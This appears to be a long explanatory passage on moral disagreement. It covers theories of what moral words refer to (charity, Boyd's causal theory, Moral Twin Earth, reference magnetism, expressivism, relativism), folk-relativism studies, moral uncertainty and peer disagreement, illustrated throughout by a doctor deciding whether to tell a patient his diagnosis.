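The islanders and the missionary apply the word to very different people. If application determines meaning, they mean different things by it, and if disagreement requires a shared meaning, they don't disagree. Each theory of what makes words for "good" mean the same has to reject or weaken at least one of these claims. Much of the debate is about *reference*, the property or thing a word picks out. The debate is mostly about thin words such as "good" and "ought", because thick ones such as "cruel" already limit what people can apply them to.

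### Charitable interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out what foreign speakers mean from what they say and when they say it. If a visitor hears people shout the same word whenever it starts to rain, "rain" is a better translation than "sunshine", which would make them wrong about the weather every time. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should choose a translation that makes most of what people say true.

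In Hare's story, charity seems to favour translating the islanders' word as something like "fierce", because that makes most of what they say with it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this makes it hard to see how they and the missionary could be talking about the same property. Charity also makes it hard for a whole society to be badly wrong about morals. If nearly everyone in a country approves of slavery, a charitable interpreter might conclude that their word for "right" picks out a property that slavery really has. A foreign abolitionist who told them that slavery was wrong would then be talking about a different property, not contradicting them.

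A defender of charity can reply that an interpreter has to make sense of everything people say and do, not one word at a time. The islanders use their word for "good" when they decide whom to admire and how to bring up their sons, and translating it as "fierce" would leave this out. An interpreter can also accept that people make mistakes she can explain, such as slave owners' mistakes about slavery, which makes them rich. Davidson later argued that people can disagree about some values only if they share many others.

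Real societies also have more in common than Hare's missionary and islanders do. The doctor and the daughter in the diagnosis case both call it good to relieve pain, visit the sick and keep promises. An interpreter looking for the translation that makes most of their statements true could translate both their words as "good" and conclude that one of them is wrong about this patient. But the principle of charity doesn't specify exactly how much two people must agree to mean the same thing, so it can't settle cases in which they agree on about half of what they call good.

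### Moral Twin Earth

Richard Boyd, a moral realist, rejected the claim that meaning depends on application. He held that there is "a single objective property which we're all talking about" when we call things good in a moral sense, even if we are wrong about which things have it. He modeled this on how scientific words refer. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O, and some thought it was an element. They were still talking about H2O, because H2O was what they drank and washed in, and what led them to use the word.

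Hilary Putnam had supported this view of "water" with a thought experiment. On a planet called Twin Earth, a liquid that looks and tastes like water fills the lakes, but it is a different chemical, XYZ, which the people there call "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, even though neither side could tell the liquids apart by looking. So if someone from Twin Earth says that water is XYZ and we say it is H2O, we are not disagreeing.

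Boyd's theory is that "good" refers to the property that causally regulates how people use the word. A property does this when causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say about the good approximately true of that property. Suppose that goodness consists in meeting human needs. People whose needs go unmet fall ill, complain and sometimes rebel, and this may gradually change what their society calls good. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, notes that Boyd could therefore treat past defences of slavery and the divine right of kings as mistakes about the same property we now call good. Boyd compared this with Newtonian physicists, who were wrong about space and time but still talked about mass.

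Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story to argue against Boyd. On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "good" to think about one another's well-being, normally try to do what they call good, and treat it as especially important when deciding what to do. In this story, our use of "good" is regulated by how much happiness an act produces, and theirs by whether the act follows a rule that one could will everyone to follow. On Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties, so if we say it is good to kill one innocent person to save many and they say it is not, both statements could be true. Horgan and Timmons think it is clear that we would be disagreeing with the people on Moral Twin Earth, unlike in the case of water, and that the causal theory must therefore be wrong about moral words.

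Väyrynen replies that the argument overlooks Boyd's condition that the causal links must give people enough access to goodness to learn more about it over time. If people on the two planets would come to agree by continuing to reason without bias, they were probably talking about the same property. If they wouldn't, at least one side is failing to learn about goodness, perhaps because its starting beliefs are too far off or its methods don't suit the subject. Väyrynen thinks it is then no longer clear that both sides mean the same thing by "good".

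This is a good defence of Boyd, but it makes his theory hard to apply. Whether the doctor and the daughter are talking about the same property would depend on what their communities would come to believe after long reflection, which nobody knows.

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, suggests another way to save the comparison with "water". Scientists decide which samples of liquid belong to the same kind, but he thinks moral theory should decide which acts do. Even if happiness and obedience to a fair rule are different natural properties, instances of both could belong to one moral kind, and the two planets' words could then refer to the same thing. But each planet has its own moral theory and may group acts differently, so his proposal works only if one of these theories is better than the other.

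### Can we trust judgements about invented languages?

Janice Dowell doubts that we can learn anything about reference from Moral Twin Earth. Putnam asked people to apply their own word "water" to an unfamiliar case, and competent English speakers are good at that. Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an invented language means the same as one of ours. Speaking English doesn't qualify anyone to answer this question, so Dowell thinks the answers are poor evidence.

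Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, accepts her point for the sake of argument and offers a case with only one speaker. An astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows that the astronaut comes from one of two planets, but not which, and explains this. On C-Earth, total happiness regulates the use of moral words, and everyone thinks it right to push a man off a bridge if his body will stop a trolley that would kill five people. On D-Earth, treating people as ends in themselves regulates the use of moral words, and everyone thinks it wrong to push him. The astronaut says it is wrong. The nurse then finds out that the ship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled the astronaut's moral judgement.

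If Boyd's theory is correct, the astronaut should now conclude that it is right to push the man. Sinhababu thinks the news doesn't settle the question. By contrast, if the astronaut had said that water was H2O and then learned that XYZ regulated the use of "water" at home, the astronaut could reasonably accept that water was XYZ.

Similarly, if the doctor discovered that fear of lawsuits had always regulated what her hospital calls "good for the patient", she would not conclude that avoiding lawsuits is what is good for him.

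Sinhababu also imagines a case in which racism, sexism and contempt for the poor regulate the use of moral words more strongly than anything else does over the whole of history. Boyd's theory seems to imply that these attitudes would then be morally right. A defender of the theory could answer that such influences distort moral knowledge rather than increase it. But people could also get steadily better at recognising what keeps a hierarchy in place, and the defender has to explain why that would not count as learning about the property their moral words refer to.

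### The role of "good" in deciding what to do

Both Hare's story and Moral Twin Earth suggest that two words mean the same if people use them in the same way to decide what to do. Ralph Wedgwood developed this idea into a realist theory in 2001. His theory resembles a common explanation of "and", on which the word gets its meaning from the rules for using it. For example, anyone who accepts "it is cold and it is wet" is committed to accepting that it is cold and that it is wet. Similarly, someone who accepts that telling the truth is the better thing for her to do is committed to preferring it. On Wedgwood's theory, "better thing to do" refers to whatever relation between two acts makes that preference correct. The missionary and an islander who each use a word in this way can therefore refer to the same relation, even if they apply their words to different acts.

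One objection is that people sometimes believe they ought to do something but don't want to do it. Wedgwood can reply that a rule can commit someone to a preference they fail to form, just as a tired person may accept two statements and not notice what follows from them.

It is harder to explain how a word's role could pick out a single property. The rules for "and" pick out a single meaning because only one way of combining sentences makes them reliable. The rule for "better" does the same only if there is a fact about which preferences are correct, and that is what the missionary and the islanders are arguing about. This need not worry a realist, who already believes in such facts, but she can't use the theory to persuade someone who doubts them.

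The theory also fits "ought" better than "good for him". The doctor might accept that silence would be good for her patient and still prefer to tell him, because she thinks she must not lie. She and the daughter may therefore mean the same by "what we ought to do" but different things by "what is good for him".

### Reference magnetism

David Lewis argued that what a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidate properties are. More natural properties mark real divisions in the world, and they are easier to refer to. "Green" refers to being green, rather than to being green until the year 3000 and blue afterwards, although both fit everything anyone has ever said about grass. Philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism* because natural properties seem to attract words.

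Mark van Roojen in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson in 2016, answered Moral Twin Earth with reference magnetism, the idea that words tend to refer to more natural properties. A scoring system shows how this could work. Suppose that producing happiness fits 90% of what people call right on Earth and 60% on Moral Twin Earth, while respecting persons fits 60% on Earth and 90% on Moral Twin Earth. If only fit counts, the two planets' words for "right" refer to different properties. Now suppose that respecting persons is the more natural property and gets 40 extra points. It then beats happiness by 100 to 90 on Earth and by 130 to 60 on Moral Twin Earth, so both words refer to it. Everyone on Earth who calls an act right because it produces the most happiness would then have the wrong theory of rightness.

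If the bonus is only 20 points, happiness still scores higher on Earth, 90 to 80, and the two sides talk past each other. An opponent can therefore always describe a planet whose people use the word so differently that the attraction is too weak to make the meanings match. It is also hard to say why a moral property should be especially natural, since respect for persons does not appear in physics. Van Roojen suggests that each subject has its own standard of naturalness, so a property can be natural for ethics if ethical theory needs it for its explanations. This is plausible, but like Sayre-McCord's proposal, it depends on there being one best ethical theory.

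The encyclopedia's entry on moral disagreement raises a more general problem. Speakers seem to disagree because "right" plays the same part in their lives. A theory of reference needs to explain why words that play this part also refer to the same property, and the naturalness of a property doesn't obviously explain this.

### Disagreement in attitude

Hare argued that the missionary and the islanders share a meaning because they both use "good" to commend. They disagree because they commend different people, and they can do so without either describing a property that the other denies. Later expressivists agree that moral disagreement is a conflict between attitudes or plans.

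One objection is that people can want incompatible things without disagreeing. Two bidders at an auction can want the same painting without either thinking the other is making a mistake. Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism can explain how disagreement differs from this. On his account, when the doctor says that the daughter ought to tell her father, the doctor is planning what to do in the daughter's position, with the same father and information. The daughter plans to keep quiet in that position, so their plans conflict. The bidders need not disagree, because each can accept that the other should go on bidding.

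Expressivists also have to explain what it means to be wrong about a moral question. Simon Blackburn says that when we wonder whether we are wrong, we are wondering whether our attitudes would survive better information and more sympathy. On this account, the doctor can have doubts and can call the daughter wrong, but the account gives no fact, independent of anyone's attitudes, that could show which of them is right.

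Moral beliefs usually come with attitudes, so a realist can accept that such disputes feel like disagreements because attitudes clash. But then, as the encyclopedia's entry points out, realism does not explain that feeling, so the feeling is not evidence for realism.

### The relativisms of Harman and Wong

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) compares moral judgements with judgements about height. George may be tall for a man but short for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without naming a comparison group. Likewise, on this view, an act is right or wrong only in relation to a set of moral demands.

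To argue for this view, Harman assumes that a moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or fail to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or some mental defect. He then argues that people can reject a demand without any of these faults. One of his examples comes from Brandt's fieldwork, which suggested that the Hopi did not accept as strong a demand to spare animals as middle-class Americans did. Another is a professional criminal who has no qualms about killing for money. The demand not to kill may therefore not apply to the criminal, and Harman says it would be a misuse of language to judge him by a morality he doesn't accept. This is hard to believe, because most people would say that a killer without qualms does something terribly wrong. Someone who is sure of this can reject Harman's assumption about when moral demands apply.

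Relativism also seems to turn real disagreements into misunderstandings. If an American says that hurting animals is wrong according to one morality, and a Hopi says that it is not wrong according to another, both may be right. Harman replies that people normally assume they are speaking about the same moral demands, so they at least intend to disagree. If that assumption is mistaken, "they really are talking past each other despite their intentions". He admits that his reply only partly meets the objection.

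In the diagnosis case, a follower of Harman would ask which demands the daughter accepts. She may accept more than one morality. Harman mentions Antigone, who in the Greek tragedy must choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. If the daughter accepts both a duty of trustworthiness and a duty to protect her father from bad news, then "she ought to tell him" and "she ought not to tell him" could both be true, each relative to one of those duties.

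David Wong's relativism rules out more. He thinks moralities serve functions, such as helping people cooperate and live worthwhile lives. Human nature limits which moralities can serve these functions, but more than one can serve them well. A morality that left people lonely and afraid would be bad, no matter who accepted it. One that prioritizes family harmony and another that prioritizes individual choice might both be adequate. Wong can still say that the doctor and the daughter disagree, even if what each says is true relative to an adequate morality, because they recommend things that cannot both happen.

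A critic could ask who decides what morality is for, since people who value harmony and people who value choice may also disagree about what makes a life worthwhile. Wong can accept some of this disagreement, but the more he accepts, the fewer moralities he can rule out.

Other relativists try to keep both shared meaning and real disagreement. On their view, "he ought to be told" expresses the same claim whoever says it, but its truth depends on the standards of the person judging it. The doctor and the daughter therefore accept and reject the same claim, and nobody can consistently agree with both of them. It is less clear why they should go on arguing if each is right by her own standards.

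### Arguments about how to use a word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) point out that people can use a word with different meanings and still disagree about which meaning it should have, which they call *metalinguistic negotiation*. In one of their examples, sports commentators argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great athlete. They all know the relevant facts about the horse, but one of them uses "athlete" only for human beings. They may care about the answer because it affects which achievements people honour. In the diagnosis case, the doctor and the daughter may similarly be arguing about what "good for the patient" should mean, because the hospital will do whatever that phrase refers to.

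People who argue about right and wrong rarely think they are arguing about words, which counts against this account. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people often don't know what drives their arguments, and that the commentators, for example, probably think they are talking about the horse.

A more serious objection is that the same puzzle arises for the word "should". If the doctor says "good" should cover knowing the truth and the daughter says it should not, they must either mean the same thing by "should" or disagree in some other way. The encyclopedia's entry points out that a realist gains little from this account unless she can explain that disagreement too.

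In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) argue that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words or saying incompatible things. In one of their examples, a man who expects a match to begin when it next rains sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will start soon. A woman replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but she is clearly disagreeing with him, because they both know that a west wind will drive the clouds away.

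They apply this to two communities with different meanings for "obligatory". A member of one says giving to charity is obligatory, and a member of the other says it is not. Even if both are right in their own terms, the first probably believes there are usually especially weighty reasons to give to charity, while the second doesn't, so they disagree about something that matters. The doctor and the daughter could disagree in the same way about how strong the reasons for telling the patient are, whatever each means by "good".

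This convincingly answers the claim that disagreement requires a shared meaning for the word in dispute. But it assumes that the speakers share some other concept, such as a weighty reason or what one ought to do all things considered. If their words for these also refer to different things, the same problem arises for those words.

### Eklund's problem

Matti Eklund examines that possibility in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Imagine a community with a word, "ought*", that guides their actions exactly as "ought" guides ours. When they conclude that they ought* to do something, they stop deliberating and do it. But their word refers to a different property, so in a case like the diagnosis case, it could be true both that we ought to tell the patient and that we ought* to keep quiet.

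A doctor who knows all this may still wonder which word to follow. If she asks what she *ought* to do, the answer is to tell him, since that is what our word picks out, but if she asks what she *ought\** to do, the answer is to keep quiet. Using either word to choose between them just leads back to the action that word picks out. She could invent a third word to judge between them, but she would then have to ask why she should follow that one. She seems to have a real question, yet any way of stating it uses one of the words whose authority she wants to question.

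The problem is worst for a realist who thinks that the world itself favours some ways of acting. If both communities speak truly and their words guide action equally well, it is hard to say why the fact that we *ought* to do something should count for more than the fact that we *ought\** not to. The realist can try to show that no community could have a word that guides action as ours does but refers to something else. Wedgwood's theory would show this if it works, because any word that guides action in this way would have the same reference as ours. Boyd's theory would not, since different properties could regulate words with the same role.

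Another response is that once the doctor knows what each word picks out and what will happen to her patient, she has nothing left to ask and just has to decide what to do. This suits an expressivist, who thinks deciding which word to follow is part of deciding how to live. A realist could also accept that there is a question nobody can put into words, but it is hard to see how anyone could look for the answer.

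### Do people think such disputes have one right answer?

Philosophers have usually relied on their own judgement that the missionary and the islanders disagree and that only one side can be right. Psychologists have tested whether other people share this judgement, and in several early studies most participants did. In a 2004 experiment by Shaun Nichols, about 78% chose an answer implying that only one of two people could be right about whether it is okay to hit others just because you feel like it. Children were even more certain. But the two people described in such studies usually seemed to come from the same culture.

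In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues told 223 students in New York about a man who stabs a passer-by to test his new knife and a father who kills his child for being ugly. In each case, one of the participant's classmates thinks the act is wrong and another judge thinks it is permissible. The other judge was a fellow student for some participants, a warrior from an invented Amazonian tribe for others, and an extraterrestrial who cares only about making pentagons for the rest. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. Average agreement was 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the warrior and 3.2 for the extraterrestrial.

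Students in Singapore showed the same pattern, though the effect was smaller. The pattern did not extend to ordinary facts. When a classmate thought Napoleon rode into battle on a horse and the warrior thought he flew there in a helicopter, participants mostly said one of them must be wrong. Sarkissian and colleagues concluded that people become more relativist as they think about more unfamiliar ways of life.

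Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected a misunderstanding of the kind Duncker had described. Participants might have supposed that the warrior thought the stabbing was a ritual the victim had agreed to. The warrior and the student would then be judging different acts, and both could be right. In a repeat with 615 people in the United States, the averages fell in the same way, from 5.8 to 4.9 to 4.3. But participants were also less confident that the warrior or the extraterrestrial understood that people don't want to be stabbed or killed.

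In a new experiment with 244 people, the team specified that the stabbing victim was innocent and unwilling and that the child was healthy. The second judge now said that the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong". Participants could answer that only the person who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were, or that there was no truth of the matter. Most now chose the first answer, both when the second judge was an American and when he came from the tribe, with no significant difference between the two cases. Only about half chose it when the second judge was an extraterrestrial. In a further experiment that varied whether the extraterrestrial could understand the act, the team again found high rates of the first answer.

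The team had changed the descriptions and the possible answers at the same time, so the new result doesn't show how much of the earlier relativism came from misunderstanding. But it shows that many people think a stranger from a very different culture can be wrong about a plainly unjust killing. Sousa and colleagues think perceived injustice makes the difference. If so, people may be less inclined to look for one right answer in the diagnosis case, because the family sees its silence as kindness, not injustice. None of these experiments tested a case like that.

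No survey could show that there is a right answer. Mackie thought that ordinary moral talk assumes objective values and that this assumption is false. The experiments do count against a theory that every dispute between cultures is only a difference in what the two sides mean by their words, since many people apparently don't use moral words that way.

### The diagnosis case under each theory

Suppose the doctor and the daughter agree about everything that will happen if they tell the patient, but still disagree about whether telling him would be good. The table gives each theory's account of their dispute.

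| Theory | Do they disagree? | Is there a fact they could be wrong about? |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable interpretation | Yes, if they agree about enough other cases | Yes, but neither can be wrong about most of what she calls good |
| Boyd's causal theory | Yes, if the same property regulates both their words | Yes, and whole communities could be wrong about it |
| Wedgwood's theory of the word's role | Yes, if they use the word in the same way to decide what to do | Yes, if some preferences are correct |
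| Reference magnetism | Yes, if the same property attracts both their words | Yes, and whole communities could be wrong about it |
| Expressivism | Yes, in their attitudes or plans | No fact independent of attitudes, though each can call the other wrong |
| Harman's relativism | Only if they are speaking about the same moral demands | Yes, about what those demands require |
| Wong's relativism | Yes, because they recommend incompatible acts | Yes, about whether a morality is adequate and what it requires |
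| Metalinguistic negotiation | Yes, about what "good" should mean | Only if there is a fact about what it should mean |
| Elliott and Isserow's account | Yes, if they have conflicting beliefs about the reasons for telling him | Yes, about how strong those reasons are |

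## What there is to be uncertain about, and how far disagreement should lower confidence

The doctor in the diagnosis case probably can't settle which of these theories is true before she next sees her patient. She may also be unsure about several other things, and what would help with one may be useless for another.

### Four things the doctor may not know

She may not know how he will take the news. This is an ordinary question of fact, and a colleague who has broken bad news to hundreds of patients could help her answer it.

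Even with that settled, she may not know whether directing his own life matters more for his good than an untroubled death among people who look after him. Her colleague would be less help here, because knowing how patients react isn't enough to decide which matters more.

The doctor may also wonder which property the word "good" refers to. A realist can say that, for the doctor's own use of the word, this is the same as the previous question, just as people learned what water is and what "water" refers to in one discovery. But what the daughter's word refers to is a separate question, because the doctor could be certain that a patient's good, in the doctor's own sense, consists in directing his own life, and still have no idea whether the daughter is contradicting her or talking about something else.

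Finally, there may be no correct answer. She can suspect this and still be a moral realist, since some realists accept that certain moral questions have no answer, because the words are vague or because the values at stake have no common measure. Perhaps nothing makes a sad month with the truth better or worse than a calm month without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement mentions a difficulty. Competent people should be able to notice when a question has no answer and become less sure of their views on it, yet they argue most fiercely about some of the questions that would have to lack one.

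People without philosophical training seem to separate doubts about facts from doubts about values. In *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024), 265 people described a moral issue they were unsure about and rated possible reasons for their doubt. Their answers fell into three groups: missing information, unclear consequences and uncertainty about values. In a second study, 402 people read eight invented cases. Making the facts less certain mainly increased the first two kinds of doubt, and adding a conflict of values mainly increased the third. Each change also had a smaller effect on the other source of doubt, so people who are unsure about facts may also report being unsure about values, and vice versa.

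### Uncertainty without moral facts

For a realist, moral uncertainty works like any other uncertainty. The claim that the patient ought to be told is either true or false, and the doctor has some credence in it between 0 and 1.

A relativist can be uncertain about what a set of standards requires. If the standards are a society's, the doctor could reduce her uncertainty by asking around, though she might find that its standards conflict. If they are her own, she has to examine her own views, and she may not know herself well. A doctor who grew up in Seoul and trained in Boston could also be unsure whose standards apply to her.

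Most people in Theisen's later studies understood moral uncertainty in one of these ways or as mixed feelings. In the second of these studies, relativist readings made up more than two thirds of the answers, and people's most common aim in resolving the uncertainty was to learn about themselves and their own views. But the wording of the options affected the answers. Mixed feelings had been the most popular reading in the first study, and fewer people chose it after Theisen rewrote the options to make the contrast sharper.

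Expressivists have a harder time explaining what moral uncertainty is. The best-known statement of this difficulty is Michael Smith's 2002 paper, reprinted as *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2009). *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman, 2003), a commentary on Smith's paper, describes three ways in which a judgement about value can vary. *Certitude* is how confident the person is, *robustness* is how well that confidence would survive new information, and *importance* is how much the person judges the thing to matter.

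Confidence in a moral judgement can vary independently of how serious the wrong is. A doctor might be 99% sure that a white lie about the hospital food is slightly wrong, but only 40% sure that lying about a patient's cancer is gravely wrong. If these judgements are beliefs, what she believes includes how wrong the lie is, and she believes it with some degree of confidence. If they are desires, they seem to have too few features to represent both, because a desire varies only in strength and stability. If its strength represents how wrong the lie is, its stability can't represent confidence, because someone can be quite sure of whatever his newspaper tells him and still change his mind when he changes newspapers.

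One reply adds a second layer of desire. The strength of the doctor's wish to be honest would show how important she thinks honesty is, and the strength of her wish to have that wish would show how sure she is. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object that a demon might threaten to harm her family unless she wants to keep all her promises. She would then strongly wish to have this desire, but she would be no surer that she has a reason to keep them all.

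Lenman suggests that when someone wonders whether an act is wrong, she is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove of it. For this to explain moral judgement without assuming it, "improved" has to mean something non-moral, such as better informed and cleverer. The doctor can be unsure what such a person would think, but MacAskill and colleagues reply that she can also be unsure whether the approval of a cleverer self would make an act right. Lenman's account leaves out this second doubt.

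Michael Ridge once tried to explain how sure a person is of a moral judgement by how strongly she wants to follow an ideal adviser, compared with her other desires. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson pointed out that this has an absurd result: if she fell in love, her other desires would grow stronger, and she would automatically become less sure of all her moral judgements.

In *Normative certitude for expressivists*, Ridge (2018) gave up this theory for a simpler one. On a common view of credence, how confident someone is in a claim depends on what she would risk on its truth, whether money or anything else she cares about. Carrying an umbrella on a dry morning, for example, is a small bet on rain. Ridge argues that expressivists can say the same about moral claims, so they don't need to find confidence inside the desire. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* argues against this solution.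 One difficulty, which James Dreier had pointed out, is that nobody can easily say what would count as winning a bet on a basic moral principle. Without a way to settle such bets, an observer can judge the doctor's confidence only from her ordinary choices. If she gives up an evening's pay to avoid a lie, she may think it 90% likely that the lie is slightly wrong, or 10% likely that it is nine times worse. Her choice doesn't show which, and this is the same problem that made the younger brother indistinguishable from his sister.

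A realist who defines credence by betting also has this problem, so the problem gives him no advantage over Ridge. He can avoid it by saying that credence is strength of belief, but an expressivist can't say that so easily about moral judgements.

In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins accepts that moral doubt differs from uncertain belief. On this view, a doctor in doubt has conflicting attitudes to the same act, which calls for a different response than missing knowledge does. But people in moral doubt often feel they have yet to find something out. Ridge makes this objection to a related theory, which likens moral doubt to hesitating over whether to call a man with thinning hair bald, a question nobody agonises over.

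Some opponents of realism think people can still find out something, namely what they would value after thinking about it for long enough, with all the information and experience they wanted. The doctor may now regard silence as deceit. If she spent a year with families like her patient's, and talked to people who had found out too late that they were dying, she might see it differently, and she would probably count the change as an insight. She can be wrong about where such reflection would lead her, so she can be uncertain about it even if there are no moral facts.

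The values the doctor would reach may depend on how she reflects. If she read Kant before she met the families, she might reach different ones. There would then be no single answer to what she would value, and more reflection would not produce one, so at some point she would have to decide what she stood for. Someone with no settled view loses little by putting off that decision, but a doctor who has already thought hard about honesty would have to suspend a conviction she has reason to keep while she waited.

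These accounts differ in how much a foreign opinion should count. To a realist, it may be evidence about the truth. To a cultural relativist, the Brahmans' view of a widow's meal is no evidence of what the standards of Hyde Park require. If the doctor wants to know what she would value after reflection, other people's conclusions are evidence to the extent that those people are like her.

### Disagreement between equals

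Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets £43 each and the other gets £45. They are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober. Most people would say that each should be much less sure of her own figure, even if one of them did the sum correctly.

*Conciliationism* extends this to disagreement in general. It holds that someone who learns that a *peer* disagrees with her should drop her belief or become less confident in it. A peer is someone about as well informed and as good at thinking about the matter as she is. If the doctor is 90% sure that her patient ought to be told, and the daughter, a peer, is only 10% sure, both might move to 50%.

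Sarah McGrath applied a similar idea to ethics in 2008. She argued that you don't know something if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. She was thinking of contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. Nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, and McGrath doesn't treat the rare person who disagrees with such a consensus as a peer. Opinion may be less evenly divided than it looks even on the contested questions, since some studies have found clear majorities on several of them.

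The doctor also has to decide whether the daughter is her peer. Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as evidence*, finds that philosophers divide over a principle usually called independence. Under this principle, the doctor may not use the disputed reasoning to judge how reliable the daughter is. Otherwise, because the doctor believes silence is wrong, she could call the daughter a poor judge for thinking it right, and she could dismiss anyone who disagreed with her in the same way.

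With the bill, the friends can set aside the disputed sum and judge each other by their past sums. The doctor has much less to go by in ethics, because nobody has a list of moral questions with agreed answers to test the daughter on. The doctor could ask whether she is kind, clear-headed and honest, but honesty is part of what they disagree about. Katia Vavova argued in 2014 that very deep disagreement may therefore give people less reason to change their minds, since the more they disagree about, the less they have left to judge each other by. People could use this argument as an excuse to ignore strangers, but lacking grounds to call someone a peer is not a reason to think her a worse judge.

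The opposing view, *steadfastness*, allows people to keep a belief that they hold for good reasons. If the doctor has noticed something about trust that the daughter overlooked, the doctor would discard something she knows by moving halfway toward the daughter's opinion. An abolitionist in a town of slave owners would have had to make such concessions almost daily. The slave owners also thought they had good reasons, so they would have claimed the same right to stand firm. A steadfast philosopher can consistently answer that they were mistaken, and that only people whose reasons really are good have that right. But this answer doesn't help someone work out whether her own reasons are good.

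Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard conciliationists should be less sure of it. David Christensen, who defends the view, said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he was less confident in it than he would be if all the excellent people in the field accepted it. He also suspected that he was a bit more confident in it than it allowed.

The doctor has to choose what to do whichever view is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on disagreement explains that a dispute over what to do can be restated as a dispute over a claim, such as "we should tell him", but that people still have to choose what to do. A doctor whose confidence in that claim has fallen to 50% still has to answer when her patient asks what the tests showed.

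### "Had I been raised there"

Nine out of ten American doctors in the 1961 survey did not tell patients they had cancer. If the doctor had trained then, she would probably have kept quiet too. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, examines the unease people feel when they discover that one of their beliefs depends on an arbitrary feature of their background.

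A belief can't be discredited merely because it depends on one's upbringing. A child who never went to school might not believe in bacteria, but that is no reason for anyone else to doubt them. Mogensen argues that if learning of such a dependence does undermine a belief, it is because disagreement matters. On this view, the doctor of 1961 is troubling because she could have been just as intelligent and caring and would still have disagreed.

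Mogensen considers two objections. People sometimes feel the unease even when nobody seems to disagree, and if disagreement alone explains it, it is unclear why learning where a belief came from should make any difference. He thinks his proposal can meet both. One possible answer to the second is that learning a belief's history can remove a reason for dismissing opponents. The doctor may have assumed that her profession turned to disclosure because it had studied the question more carefully than the families had. She can no longer assume this if she learns that hospitals were mainly afraid of lawsuits, but she has some reason to trust her training if she learns that doctors changed their minds after seeing how patients coped with the truth.

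J. L. Mackie suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. This could be true whether or not there are moral facts. But if people approve of whatever their neighbours do, their approval is poor evidence about which way of life is better. This applies to approval in the doctor's own society too.

Other philosophers express the worry through the idea of *safety*. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have arrived at a false one by the same method, and some think that knowledge requires this. Suppose the doctor is right that her patient ought to be told. If others used her method and reached the opposite conclusion, perhaps she could easily have done so too, in which case she was only lucky. Whether others did use her method depends on how we describe it. If she accepted what her teachers said, the doctor of 1961 used the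 same method. But if she listened to patients who had learned the truth, the doctor of 1961 could hardly have done the same, because there were so few of them.

### Opponents who do not exist

William Tolhurst argued in 1987 that disagreement can be a problem even if it never occurs. He reasoned that if someone is justified in believing a claim, no one could be like her in every relevant respect and believe the opposite. But whenever someone accepts a moral claim, there could be such a person, who shares all her beliefs about the facts, reasons equally well and still denies the claim. He concluded that no moral belief is justified, at least if moral beliefs are what realists take them to be.

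Both steps are open to doubt. Some philosophers hold that the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, which would make the first step false. A realist can challenge the second by saying that people have a special ability to recognise moral truths. Someone who saw nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun would then lack this ability, however good he was at logic. Tolhurst foresaw this reply and thought it would leave realists with a lot to explain, but he didn't rule it out and considered his argument inconclusive.

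His argument also doesn't help the doctor work out which beliefs to be less sure of. We can imagine someone who denies "pain is bad" just as easily as someone who denies "this patient ought to be told", so if the argument works, it undermines both equally. Real people at least disagree more about some beliefs than about others.

### Wong's moral ambivalence

The relativist David Wong describes a state between standing firm and moving towards one's opponent, which he calls *moral ambivalence*. It can arise when two people recognise the same goods but rank them differently. The better the doctor understands why the family puts harmony first, the more she may see its choice as one a reasonable and decent person could make. She may still put the patient's own choice first, but she no longer sees hers as the only right way to settle the conflict.

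Wong's doctor may doubt that either side is wrong, which is different from becoming less confident in one side. A doctor whose confidence fell from 90% to 50% would think there was an even chance that she had been wrong to favour telling the patient. Wong thinks his relativism, on which more than one morality can be adequate, best explains the first doctor's experience.

A realist can also explain the doctor's ambivalence. She may feel it because she now sees how strong the case for silence is and can't tell which case is stronger, as a juror may after hearing both lawyers. So her experience is weak evidence that both sides are right. Wong's account convincingly describes how a thoughtful person might respond to another culture when the conflict is between goods that both sides care about. It doesn't extend to every dispute, because someone can learn exactly why slave owners valued slavery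 and still feel no ambivalence about it.

### Ten societies against one doctor

If disagreement is evidence, we should be able to estimate how strong it is. Suppose the doctor is 90% confident that her patient ought to be told, which makes the odds 9 to 1, and then learns that ten societies disagree. Suppose each society gets such questions right 60% of the time. A given society then has a 40% chance of disagreeing with her if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong, so each dissent multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

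If the ten societies reached their views independently, she has to do this ten times:

odds = 9 × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.156

credence = 0.156 / 1.156 ≈ 0.14

Now suppose that all ten took their view from a single ancient text and never examined it. Once she has heard from one of them, the other nine tell her nothing new, so she multiplies only once:

odds = 9 × 2/3 = 6

credence = 6/7 ≈ 0.86

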